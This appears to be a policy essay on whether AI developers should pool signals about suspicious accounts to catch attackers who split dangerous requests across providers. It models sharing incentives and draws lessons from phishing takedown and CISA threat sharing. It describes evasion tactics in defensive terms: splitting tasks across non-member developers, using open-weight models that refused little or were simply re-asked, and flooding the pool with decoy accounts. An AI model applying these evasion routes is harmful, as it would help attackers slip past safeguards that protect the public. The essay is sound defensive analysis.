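The purpose needs the most careful drafting. "Safety" is too vague, since a developer could apply it to almost any breach of its terms, and "illegal activity" would cover asking how to watch a football match without paying. A list limited to mass-casualty weapons and attacks on essential services would leave out much real crime, but it would be easier to defend to the millions of people whose accounts the system might search.

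If the investigator clears the man, every developer that received her warning should also have to erase its copy. The log of exchanges would show which developers received it. Auditors could keep a minimal record of the exchange, without the conversation, so that deleting the evidence didn't hide a mistake.

Congress would also have to decide whose accounts developers may search. Letting them pool everyone's conversations would create the sort of dragnet the Dutch authority objected to. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers check their users only against accounts that another developer has investigated. The man would still escape detection if he gave none of the three developers reason to investigate him, but most users' conversations would stay with the developer that already has them.

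## Would competing providers trust one another enough to share?

Even if the law let developers exchange details of suspicious accounts, a developer might keep them to itself. If it warns a competitor about a man planning to attack a water company, it reveals that he is a customer and that its model answered him. A competitor that receives enough of these warnings could also work out what the developer's filters look for. The water company benefits most from the warning and the competitor benefits somewhat, but the developer gets nothing in return.

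The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its May brief that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if members fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. Congress could remove the first two fears with a statute, but the developers would still be competitors.

### A game between two developers

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each find one account a month that the other would like to know about. The sender of a warning loses 2 points, counting both staff time and what the warning reveals, and the recipient gains 3.

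| | Birch shares | Birch keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Alder shares | Each gains 1 | Alder loses 2, Birch gains 3 |
| Alder keeps quiet | Alder gains 3, Birch loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

If Alder and Birch decide only once whether to share, Alder does better by not sharing, whatever Birch does. It gets 3 instead of 1 if Birch shares, and 0 instead of a loss of 2 if Birch doesn't. Birch is in the same position, so neither shares, although both would be better off if both did.

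Repeating the choice every month can change this. Suppose each developer shares until the other stops, and then never shares again. Let *d* be the value today of gaining 1 next month. A developer that keeps sharing gets 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *d*). A developer that stops gets 3 this month and nothing afterwards. Continuing to share is at least as good as stopping if 1/(1 − *d*) is at least 3, which means *d* must be at least two-thirds.

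Few companies discount next month's gains by a third, so impatience probably isn't the main obstacle. It could become one if developers expected the exchange to end soon, for example because it relied on a law that Congress renews for only months at a time.

Unequal contributions are harder to fix. If Birch finds an account only one month in four, Alder still gives up 2 every month but gets back an average of 0.75. It loses 1.25 a month for as long as the arrangement lasts, however patient it is. Alder gains only if Birch sends more than two-thirds as many warnings as Alder does. Alder may have more to send because it has more users or because it spends more on detection. In the second case, Birch could save money by cutting its own detection team and relying on Alder's.

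Alder also can't see what Birch has found, so a month without a warning could mean that Birch found nothing or that it kept quiet. Withholding a warning saves Birch 2 now and puts its future gains at risk only if Alder finds out. If the chance of that is *p*, Birch shares only if *d* is at least 2/(2 + *p*).

| Chance that a withheld warning comes to light | How much the next round must be worth, compared with this one |
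|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 25% | 89% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 0% | No value is high enough |

Alder could end the arrangement after any silent month, but then it would sometimes punish Birch for honestly having nothing to report.

For split requests, 3 may be too high a value for a warning. A warning that leads Birch to the man's second question mainly protects the water company, whereas a warning about distillation protects Birch itself. If each developer's warnings were worth only 1 to the other, both would lose 1 a month by sharing, however long they continued. Developers don't want to be known as the company whose model helped an attacker, but sharing could even increase that risk, because few people will blame Birch for its part in a plan that nobody has pieced together.

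### The companies that removed fake bank websites

A similar problem arose among companies that banks hired to take down phishing sites, which imitate a bank to steal passwords. Each company looked for sites imitating its own clients and also found sites imitating its competitors' clients. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton examined six months of lists of phishing sites from several sources, including two of these companies (CircleID, 2008).

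Companies hired to remove phishing sites thought they did so within a few hours, but the researchers measured average lifetimes of a few days. In *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the research, they attributed much of the difference to companies not sharing their lists with one another. Moore said in Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* that more than a third of the pages imitating banks were unknown to the company contracted to remove them. When a company learned of a site after someone else had, the site lasted an extra two days on average. The researchers used what they called a "rough and ready" model to estimate that the lack of sharing put another $326 million a year at risk, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog (2008).

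Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* describes a proposal for companies to give competitors their unchecked lists of suspected phishing sites, so that each company could pick out the sites imitating its own clients. Moore tried to persuade the companies to do this but failed.

In some ways, sharing should have been easy here. A fake website has no privacy to protect, the companies dealt with the same problem every day, and the two that supplied lists were of broadly similar size. But finding these sites was part of the service they sold, so sharing a list gave a competitor some of the product. AI developers don't sell lists of suspects. As Moore pointed out, antivirus companies also share what they find, so competition doesn't always prevent sharing.

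### Many members, few contributors

Since 2016, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service for exchanging technical signs of attacks, such as malicious internet addresses. Only 2 of its 188 participants contributed any in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018, according to *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. Banks show some of the same reluctance, since most of those registered under section 314(b) did not cite it in any report in fiscal 2025.

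Researchers call it free-riding when members take information from a scheme without offering anything valuable in return. Some of CISA's participants had other reasons for not contributing. A few had technical problems, such as incompatible file formats, and some federal bodies told CISA they had nothing new to offer.

CISA's automated service for sharing cyber threat information came to depend on one or two large contributors, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

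| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The collapse in 2022 happened mostly because one federal participant, which had supplied about nine million items, stopped sharing. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* attributes its departure to unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants.

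That platform shared even though it was in Alder's position, sending far more than it could have received from the others. It passes on data that its own clients contribute, so each extra item probably costs it very little. If the cost of sending a warning in the game fell from 2 to almost nothing, Alder could tolerate a partner that seldom had anything to send. Cheap, automatic sharing might therefore achieve more than punishing members that contribute little. But a warning about a person requires a careful, expensive investigation first.

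The best evidence on why people share comes from *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed the senior security managers who belonged to Switzerland's national centre for exchanging warnings about cyberattacks. Of 424 members, 262 replied. Those who expected help in return tended to share more often and to respond more to other members' warnings. Those who found sharing laborious did less of both. Hoping for a better reputation in the group made no measurable difference.

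These results fit the game quite well, since expected returns and costs both seem to matter. But they are the managers' own accounts, collected at one time, so they can't establish that expecting help causes people to share. A manager who has already shared a lot may have come to expect help because others reciprocated.

Counting contributions can also mislead. Eleven of the 17 participants in CISA's service who gave the inspector general feedback for the 2020 report said its indicators lacked the context they needed to act, and some had received false alarms. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) argues that context is often as important as the indicator. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) proposes judging members by the quality of what they send. If members were judged by volume, an AI developer could look cooperative by sending thousands of trivial flags while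 withholding the few accounts worth investigating.

### What the schemes' rules could change

The Swiss centre vets its members with background checks, and they meet in person to discuss the details of a threat. Even so, members on average reported commenting on warnings somewhere between "rarely" (less than 10% of the time) and "occasionally" (about 30%). CISA's service is open to almost anyone who signs its terms, and nearly all of its early participants only received information. Vetting may explain some of the difference, but the two studies measured different things.

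Graded confidentiality lets a contributor decide how widely its information may be shared. CISA uses the coloured labels of the Traffic Light Protocol to do this, and keeps separate collections for different groups. Federal bodies were still reluctant to contribute to the public collection in 2024, and some would share only with other federal bodies. The grades may have persuaded them to share some information, though with a smaller audience.

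CISA also removes contributors' names. Doing the same for AI developers would spare them some embarrassment, but it would make free-riding harder to punish, because Alder can't stop sharing with Birch for contributing nothing if it doesn't know who sent what. A host could solve this by keeping a private count of each member's contributions. Anonymity would be weak anyway in a group as small as the Forum, which has six members, because a warning that described an unusual product feature would identify its sender.

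A neutral host may help most. The two anti-phishing companies gave Moore and Clayton lists that they would not give each other. The Frontier Model Forum already hosts sharing among its members, and it could also make withholding riskier. Its staff could open test accounts at each developer, use them all in the same suspicious way, and count how many warnings each developer sent back. If Birch reported 2 of 20 test accounts and the others reported about 15, Birch would have to explain the difference. The older schemes don't show how well this would work, because no study compared the same members before and after a rule change.

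### Requests that no member sees

A pool can combine only the requests its members receive. If six of ten capable developers belonged to it and the man chose three of the ten at random, there would be a two-in-three chance that at least two of his requests reached members, and a one-in-six chance that all three did. But the Frontier Model Forum publishes its list of members, so he doesn't have to choose at random. He can send one request to a member and two elsewhere, leaving the members nothing to combine. The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership, which would make this evasion harder.

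He could also avoid every provider by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail the best models companies offer to the public. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on a general index 93 days earlier. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have stronger models that they haven't released.

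The gap between open-weight and frontier models is wider for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used different tests and found a gap at the upper end of the mid-2026 range.

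Someone with an open-weight model may not need to split a request at all. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests. One model occasionally refused, so the testers asked again. Another, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A model three months behind the frontier could easily answer the man's questions about pump controllers, write a simple script and draft a polite email. Pooling signals would catch him only if he used the large developers' models for convenience, as many people OpenAI has banned apparently did.

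Pooled detection is therefore most useful for tasks that only the strongest models can do, which may also be the most dangerous ones. In April 2026, some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen were in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and anyone who wanted those abilities then had to go through a provider. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and a pool that stopped attackers from using the newest models would preserve some of that time. If a new model could find an unknown flaw in a pump controller, even four months might be enough for the water company to fix it.

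The protection is brief for each ability, but it starts again whenever a stronger closed model appears. The harder problem is an attacker who combines open and closed models, as in the experiments on decomposition. The pool then has more than one piece only if at least two parts of the task need the strongest models and the attacker sends them to different members. Pooling could therefore probably catch only a small fraction of the dangerous tasks worth worrying about.

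### Developers in different countries

Anthropic has accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of copying Claude, so it is unlikely to send Moonshot a list of suspicious accounts. Some of them might be Moonshot's own, and the list would reveal which ones Anthropic had detected. Governments could also make sharing harder. A Chinese developer that received a warning about hackers working for its government might have to show that government the warning. An American developer that received a list of Chinese "criminals" could not easily tell whether it included dissidents.

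American and Chinese developers would find it easier to share information about misuse techniques, because a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens both countries. Technical warnings do cross borders, and by 2018 the participants in CISA's service included 13 foreign or international emergency response teams. But someone who split a task between an American developer and a Chinese one would probably be harder to catch than someone who split it between two American developers.

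### Planted signals

Members of a pool also need to believe the warnings they receive. Suppose a hospital group leaves Alder for Birch. Someone at Alder could report the group's accounts as suspicious, hoping that Birch will suspend them and the group will come back. There seems to be no documented case of a company doing this. Research on cyber-threat sharing mostly describes milder dishonesty, such as members withholding information out of self-interest. Mermoud and colleagues also warn that people compelled to share might send irrelevant, late or false information.

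A developer that lied would risk losing its place in the pool and any legal protection that depends on good faith. An outsider could do the same damage with less risk by opening an account in the hospital's name, asking obviously dangerous questions and waiting for Alder to report the account. Alder would report truthfully what it saw, but Birch would suspect an innocent customer. Developers could prevent much of this by sharing only details they have verified, such as an email address its owner has confirmed, and by investigating before they suspend anyone.

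A splitter might also plant false signals to hide his own. If he could fill the pool with thousands of suspicious accounts, reviewers might never reach the one that mattered. CISA attaches a score to each indicator so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones. An AI pool could instead score each sender by the share of its past warnings that recipients had confirmed. If 60 of Alder's last 100 warnings led to real evidence and only 3 of Birch's did, reviewers would know to read Alder's first. But a developer that wanted a good score would send only its surest cases, which would leave out the harmless-looking parts of a split request.
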